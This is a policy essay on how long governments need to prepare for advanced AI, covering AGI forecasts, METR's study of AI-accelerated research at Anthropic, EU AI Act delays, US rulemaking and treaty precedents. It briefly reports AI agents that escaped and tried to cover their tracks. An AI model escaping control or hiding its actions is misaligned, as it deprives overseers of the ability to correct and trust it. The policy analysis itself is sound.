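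On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so someone else will have to press for the framework for most of that year.

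Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, pledging outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in November that the call sets no deadlines and that neither the United States nor China signed.

In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely as a result, although AI had decided few races. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September Trump gathered AI executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).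 Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

| Where | Problem | Policy | Politics | Have the streams joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Accepted | A law in force, with disputed reach | Regulators are preparing to act | Mostly, for enforcing the existing law |
| US Congress | Accepted by both parties, but defined differently | Several bills | A new majority in January, and a reluctant president | Not yet |
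| Between states | Widely accepted | No text with a government behind it | The United States opposes a global scheme | No |

Nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, governments had held hearings, opened inquiries and signed declarations, but had adopted no new binding agreement. They had adopted two in about the same time after Chernobyl. Wilkinson and colleagues could reasonably answer that the 2026 incidents lacked the features they look for, since the harm fell on a handful of organisations, nobody died, and both companies responsible were American. But people could then dismiss any event that didn't lead to reform as too small to count. Testing the theory would require specifying in advance how bad a crisis must be to count.

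### Objections to counting on a crisis

The first serious AI disaster might leave nobody in a position to learn from it. The AI policy writer Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, warns that even if a shock moves legislators to act, it may come too late for governments to do anything useful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first major disaster has a 60% chance of being too small to change policy, a 30% chance of being large but recoverable, and a 10% chance of being beyond recovery. If half of the recoverable disasters lead to good rules, the chance of getting good rules from the first one is

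0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

Better preparation might turn that half into four-fifths and raise the result to 24%. Draft treaties for use after a crisis would not reduce the 10%. Emergency shutdown tools, which Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend, might reduce it if they worked on the system involved. People who fear a permanent loss of control therefore have good reason to seek restrictions before any crisis, even if they don't expect to get them.

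People may also blame the disaster on something else. Britain and the United States took about seven months to publicly attribute WannaCry to North Korea, and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. AI could make attribution harder, because an attack by an AI agent may look much like one by a human hacker, and the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to cover their tracks. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments build forensic skills and investigate jointly, so that several countries can endorse one account. The skills and the arrangements for joint investigation would have to exist before the disaster, and a joint finding by American allies might not persuade China.

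A crisis can push countries apart as well. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked. If an accident revealed how powerful a rival's AI had become, views like Ernst's would probably gain support. Leicht fears that a country that expects to fall behind might attack while it still can, and cites Japan's war with Russia in 1904 as a precedent.

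The domestic risk is a crackdown. Leicht expects that AI replacing many office workers will make voters receptive to drastic measures, some prudent and some disastrous. Frightened legislatures also grant powers that are hard to take back, as critics of the USA PATRIOT Act complain. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect only under conditions set in advance and are limited by courts and public scrutiny. Those limits might partly address Winter and Bullock's fear of abuse.

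Finally, a policy window favours whoever has a proposal ready, whether or not it is good. The industry is well placed to take advantage of this. According to gabsherm, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI in the United States, while several bodies that once brought safety expertise into government have closed or shrunk. Leicht also doubts that detailed plans for superintelligence are worth writing today, since past attempts mostly turned out not to apply.

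General measures may suffer less from this problem. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which included members of Congress, published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Nine months later, hackers were discovered to have broken into American government agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. According to gabsherm, Congress drew heavily on the commission's work when it passed a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. A duty to report attacks is useful whichever attack comes next, so the commission did not need to predict SolarWinds.

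## How much time there may be

Whether governments can draft treaties and train inspectors in time depends on when the dangerous systems arrive. Forecasts of advanced AI have moved much earlier since 2020, but they still differ by decades. No forecaster has a track record on this question, because AGI has not arrived. In a RAND review comparing the main forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

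### How forecasters choose a date

In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. The median answer in 2023 for the full automation of labour was 2116.

The dates 2047 and 2116 are now mainly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap between them shows how much definitions matter. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task could in principle do every job. Employers would need time to adopt the machines, which may explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that adoption would take 69 years. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so a minister given a forecast date needs to know what the question was.

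Surveys show how much opinion in the field varies and which way it is moving. But they may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, and some evidence suggests that forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a newer panel in November 2025. The panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

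Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's predictions and score them for accuracy. The Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platform forecasts are updated faster than surveys when there is news, and they have a good record on short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to forecasts of AGI. Platforms also need a concrete test for when AGI has arrived. These tests are less demanding than most definitions of AGI, so the dates are probably too early.

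Other forecasters build models based on computing power. In the best-known one, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when AI developers would have a comparable amount. Her median date was about 2050, and analysts who have since updated her inputs get about 2030. Such models make their assumptions explicit, so critics can dispute each one. But estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the date by decades.

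The last method is to extend a trend. METR, the independent evaluator, measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and recently perhaps faster. In December 2025 METR put the best model's at nearly five hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week from there takes three doublings:

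3 × 7 months = 21 months, or September 2027

3 × 4 months = 12 months, or December 2026

Trends like this are based on real measurements, but they cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They are also misleading if developers train models to do well on the tests.

Sarma and colleagues consider the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier forecast dates fairly robust signals, but they rate predictions of a specific year as weak. The investment signal is partly circular, because the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts.

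### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published unusually detailed accounts of how its forecasts have changed. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. By late 2025, Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario had full coding automation arriving about 21 months after publication, so at that pace it would take

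21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months

which means late 2027. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed the date to mid-2028. With more data, they later raised the 65% to about 75%.

The group then moved its forecasts for an "Automated Coder" earlier again. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new Anthropic model, and now thought that an Automated Coder needed to manage one-year tasks instead of three-year ones.

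By August they preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.2 doublings

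4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

That gives May 2028, or November 2027 if the extra speed doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested. The starting figure was also uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about four times, while a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which was probably too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

In November the group changed its forecast sharply and focused on a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

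| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In August, Lifland thought an Automated Coder was about as likely to arrive before January 2030 as after it. In November, Lifland expected the harder milestone in 2027. All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

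### METR's study of Anthropic

The main reason for the change was a study that METR published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

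METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only statistical uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied how it analysed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how far this carries over to messier real-world work.

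METR then guessed that perhaps 80% of the present acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The published version omits estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, so readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

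METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It does depend on them for access, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

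Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that AI did most of the work while people supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

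Having Claude rate Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness, although a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise in six months. A more basic problem is that greater automation does not necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies may need more and more automation just to keep progressing at the same rate.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who wrote the 2020 brain model, now works at METR but did not take part in the study.

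Models improve because companies train them with more computation and because researchers find better methods. Suppose, for simplicity, that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with no faster growth in computation, requires three units from better methods:

1 + 3 = 4

So research has to produce results three times as fast. But researchers also need computation to run experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computation for experiments matter equally, and research output grows with the square root of labour:

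output = √(labour × computation)

If computation stays the same, tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times at this step. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's final estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12, but such reports are poor evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Newer AI tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

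Lifland and colleagues work out from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive in the group. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
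| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on the speed of research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the August model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

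These methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support for the dates than it appears. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates would shift together. The February 2027 estimate is especially doubtful because it relies on the few runs of the August model that happened to predict November correctly, and the group does not yet know why the model as a whole was wrong. Lifland and colleagues call that part of their analysis highly preliminary.

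### Reasons to expect a slower pace

The acceleration might have a more ordinary cause, the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024, and AI agents were then too weak to explain that speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's ongoing thread, suggests that Anthropic got the same boost a year later. On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same amount, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice.

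This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers. It is also partly consistent with METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration. But METR claims that AI keeps it going now, and the evidence that might decide between the two explanations has been redacted.

Even if METR is right, progress may not keep accelerating. Tom Davidson, who developed an influential model of how AI could speed up AI research, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain. The shortage could still become a serious limit later, when AI produces far more research ideas than the available chips can test.

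Some researchers expect such limits to last. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates AI research, because better methods become harder to find or because progress depends on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. Critics reply that very capable systems could find ways around these bottlenecks.

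If Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, people still led or shared the other 74%. Researchers can work several times faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if people still supply the best ideas. But a company without human researchers would need AI to supply the ideas too. METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own therefore counts against the 2027 forecast, although Bot Mutiny notes that researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

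### What a government can infer

A government can't safely rule out fully automated AI research in 2027 or 2028, but it can't count on it either. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A single study moved the forecast by years, and another could move it back.

The 2027 forecasts also concern what AI can do inside a company, so they matter a great deal for inspecting frontier AI companies but much less for planning unemployment insurance.

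Sarma and colleagues think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is true for the inspectors in the earlier example, who need four years. If a government starts in December 2026, they will be ready in December 2030, which is too late in either case but well before Metaculus's forecast of 2033. The difference does matter for a measure that takes two years, because it would be ready in December 2028, in time for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

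Governments should also expect public information to lag behind events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and AI companies hold nearly all the data on it. Without the power to see that data, officials may learn of an acceleration months after it begins.

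Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation. Chipmakers then planned around it because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind, which helped keep the law true. A forecast of AGI by 2027 could likewise attract investment and lead competitors to hurry.

The forecast could also make people take the next warning less seriously. Lifland and colleagues published it partly to persuade people to pause or slow frontier AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for the industry to slow down. If companies or governments did pause or slow frontier AI development, 2027 might pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher. Many people would then remember the forecast as a false alarm, even though it assumed no deliberate slowdown and so would not have been wrong.

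## How long laws, agencies and treaties take

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, but the time governments need to prepare is easier to measure because laws, agencies and treaties have dated records. A new rule normally goes through six stages. It first has to reach the political agenda, which is the stage Kingdon studied and the hardest to predict. Officials then draft it, a legislature adopts it, engineers write technical standards for how companies can comply, an agency hires staff, and the staff start to enforce it.

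Adding these stages together overstates the lead time, because some of them can overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that drafting takes 12 months, adoption 18, standards 24, hiring and training 12, and the first investigation 6. One after another, they take

12 + 18 + 24 + 12 + 6 = 72 months

Now suppose the engineers start work as soon as there is a draft, and the agency starts hiring on the day the law passes. The law passes in month 30, the standards are ready in month 36 and the staff in month 42, so the first investigation ends in month 48. Finishing the standards sooner would no longer help, because hiring finishes last. If the agency began hiring a year earlier, the standards would finish last, and the total would fall to 42 months.

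Other stages have to happen in order. An agency cannot fine a company before a law allows it to, and nobody can comment on a standard before there is a draft. Even when stages can overlap, engineers who start early may work from a text that the legislature later changes, as happened with the European Union's AI Act.

### The EU AI Act

EU leaders asked the European Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, and the Commission proposed the Act six months later. The main dates since then come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026:

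| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member states, agrees its position |
| 9 December 2023 | The Council and the European Parliament reach a political agreement |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council approve the text |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal; it enters into force on 1 August |
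| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

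Political agreement on the EU AI Act came almost 32 months after the proposal, and the remaining votes and legal checks took another seven. Companies then had two years before most of the rules applied. The Commission could first fine the developer of a general-purpose model five years and three months after the proposal.

That total is a little unfair to the EU, because the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and the Council and Parliament added the chapter in negotiations. The fines took 32 months from the political agreement that settled those rules. A faster legislature might have finished in 2022 with a law that had few rules for the models that now cause most concern, and would then have had to amend it.

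The Commission's AI Office was ready to use its new powers fairly quickly. It sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents within about two months. Other parts of the system are still being set up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. At that meeting, the forum elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure.

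These later stages may matter more than the wording of the law. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in 2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful as technology changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, but the delays to the high-risk rules are consistent with their view.

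### How the high-risk dates moved

High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as AI used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for them. The Council and Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026, and the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. It delayed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI built into products.

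*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act requires. The EU had adopted the law in time, but neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready when it was due to apply.

The amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with almost 39 for the original Act. The EU's formal procedure can evidently be completed in well under a year, and most of the earlier delay was bargaining. But the amendment was easier to pass because everyone faced the same deadline, and because postponing a duty upsets companies much less than creating one.

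But the amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than seven months after the political agreement. A ban on a well-understood practice can start this quickly because companies don't need a long technical standard to know what it forbids.

The new high-risk dates may not hold either. The Commission had wanted the rules to start a set time after the standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates, so the rules could again be due to start before the standards are ready. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

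Protection will also arrive later than the dates on which the requirements take effect. A company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### Why the standards were late

A company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but without one a company has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, which is more complicated and expensive.

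The Commission tried to save time by overlapping the stages. It asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to start work in May 2023, seven months before the political agreement, and to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request, partly to match the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledged "significant delays" and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. That deadline seemed unrealistic, because the standards bodies had already said in April that the work would run into 2026, according to Euronews (2025).

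The standards committee gave its own explanation for the slow progress in a September 2025 presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act*. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Smith, a standards expert, adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas that had no established good practice to write down. Hundreds of experts from 35 countries took part, and Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes their heated disputes over working methods and who could participate.

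EU standards are often late, even in fields unrelated to AI. The revision of a cement standard, for example, has taken over a decade.

The first of the AI standards to be finished, on how companies should manage quality, shows where the time went:

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Request and drafting | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 |
| Public consultation | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 |
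| Revision and adoption | January to July 2026 | 6 |

Drafting thus took about three-quarters of the 38 months. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures that let them skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, which could shorten only the last stage. They also gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. This addressed drafting, the slowest stage, but was more controversial. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for the process to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

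As of October 2026, the other standards were still in development. The European Commission must also review each one before companies can rely on it, and according to its *General FAQ*, this review starts only after publication.

The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in the ten months from September 2024 to July 2025. Following the code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. But good practice in frontier AI changes within months, so a quick code that people can revise seems better than a standard that takes three years.

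### American rules, federal and state

The U.S. Congress usually leaves the details of a law to a federal agency, whose work adds to the lead time. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and answers them before it issues the final rule. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely.

The 16 rules that GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined in a 2009 report took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Towns (2009), the chair of the House oversight committee, gave the averages by agency in a letter to the White House budget director. Rules took about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency, and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The Securities and Exchange Commission is an independent agency and was exempt from the White House review that the other two faced,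 although that may not explain the whole difference.

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, found a median of only 401 days. Both results can be right, because a few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median. If five rules take 1, 1, 1, 3 and 14 years, the median is one year and the average is four. Cato's figure also excludes delays from lawsuits and any preparation before a rule first appeared in the government's published agenda.

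Important rules take longer. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that "economically significant" rules, which affect the economy by at least $100 million in a year, took 2.4 years on average, and those completed in 2016 averaged 3.8. Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation and has reason to emphasise delay, but its figures are closer to GAO's than to the Cato Institute's. Delays may be worst in workplace safety, where the federal agency has averaged 12 years for such rules and took more than 19 for its rule on silica dust, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

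Rules for frontier AI would raise new technical questions, and the companies would probably challenge them in court, so a government should expect them to take years rather than the 13-month median. An agency may skip the proposal stage in certain circumstances, which could save a lot of time in an emergency.

An election can also stop a slow rule before it is finished. President Biden ordered the reporting rule for frontier AI companies in October 2023, but it was still only a proposal when the next president revoked the order in January 2025. If a rule takes the average four years, an agency has to start it on a president's first day to finish it within a single term.

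States have moved faster. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after it was introduced and more than a year after she signed it. New York has used the time since then to prepare, and The Paypers reported in November 2026 that large frontier developers could already register.

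Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027, less than six months after the governor signed it in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York and Illinois could both learn from California, which needed two attempts to pass its own law.

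A company can publish a safety policy within a few months, but an audit requires qualified auditors and some agreement on what they should examine. Illinois's wait until 2028 is therefore understandable, but the first audits would come after the date when the AI Futures Project expects companies to have fully automated AI research. Illinois could have asked for a simpler trial audit in 2027, which would have given auditors practice and produced some information sooner.

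### Britain's testing institute

The UK AI Security Institute had a much shorter lead time than any of these laws. The British government announced the taskforce that preceded the institute, along with initial funding, on 24 April 2023. In June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth later wrote that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher at the time.

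By early September the taskforce had recruited several well-known researchers and signed agreements with outside organisations, including the group that became METR. The government turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit on 2 November, just over six months after the first announcement. The institute published test results for five models in May 2024 and took its present name in February 2025.

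Britain did this quickly mainly because it did not pass a law. The taskforce was part of an existing department and used money the government already controlled. It had the prime minister's support, and Hogarth reported directly to him and the technology secretary. The institute offered salaries well above normal civil service pay, and the November summit gave everyone a deadline. Outside organisations did some of the early work while the institute was still hiring.

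The institute was not backed by legislation, though, so it depended on companies' cooperation. At the November summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given governments that access. An institute may therefore be able to hire testers within months but still have to wait for models to test.

A body without a statute is also easy to neglect. The American testing centre, which began in the same month as the British institute and also had no law of its own, is now small and leaderless. So a government that needs testers soon should probably create the team first and pass the law while the team is working.

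### Treaties

People often use past treaties to estimate how long an international agreement on AI would take. The usual examples are chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. The answer depends greatly on when one starts counting:

| Treaty | What prompted it | From that event to signature | Formal negotiation | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | The first large-scale gas attacks, 1915 | 10 years | About six weeks | 2 years 8 months |
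| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The same attacks | 78 years | About 12 years | 4 years 3 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The first atomic bombs, 1945 | 23 years | About 3 years | 1 year 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | 2 years | 9 months | 1 year 3 months |

The two chemical weapons treaties differ mainly in what they forbid. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war, but countries could still make and store it. Negotiators could borrow language from earlier treaties, and the protocol needed no inspectors because soldiers would notice a gas attack. The 1993 convention banned possession as well, so inspectors needed access to chemical plants and military sites. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only in 1987, seven years after formal talks began.

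The non-proliferation treaty was easier to agree on in one respect, since it let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted to prevent other countries from getting the bomb. An international agency with nuclear inspectors had also existed since 1957.

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the largest expected to sell substitutes. The treaty began with gradual cuts, gave poorer countries more time and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established what caused the ozone hole, so treaties do not always require conclusive evidence.

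An AI treaty that limited training would resemble the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention more than the Montreal Protocol, because inspectors would have to examine valuable commercial and military sites. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable for cooperation on most of them. It also ranks AI as harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan checked the ranking's arithmetic by computer, but the scores behind it are one person's judgement.

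One of the obstacles that Dasdan takes from older game theory is the number of countries involved. Suppose a country gains 10 by ignoring a limit and causes harm of 100, which all countries share equally. With five countries, its own share of the harm is

100 ÷ 5 = 20

so it does better to respect the limit even if nobody forces it to. With 20 countries its share is only 5, and breaking the limit pays. This is a reason to seek an AI treaty while few countries can build frontier systems. The calculation fits pollution better than human extinction, however, since a country that caused extinction would suffer all of the harm and not just a share.

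### Why old treaties are a poor guide to an emergency

The interval between an event and a treaty can be much longer than the time governments spent working on the treaty. For most of the 78 years between the gas attacks of 1915 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments had not decided to seek such a treaty. The interval also depends on which event is chosen as the start. Counting from 1974, when scientists first warned that certain chemicals could destroy ozone, the Montreal Protocol took 13 years instead of two. The count for chemical weapons could likewise start in 1899, 16 years before the attacks, when many governments agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas.

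Like lists of famous reforms, lists of famous treaties leave out the failures. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but governments never agreed to it. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a treaty to ban making material for nuclear bombs, and they still do not have one. Including such cases would make the typical wait longer, or infinite if most attempts fail.

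An emergency can also make governments move far faster than their past record suggests. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962. The next summer they and Britain agreed in 11 days of talks to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and the ban took effect that October. But negotiators had worked on a test ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The first conventions on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl likewise required no reactor inspections. A treaty limiting AI training would probably take longer, because it would need new inspectors and new equipment.

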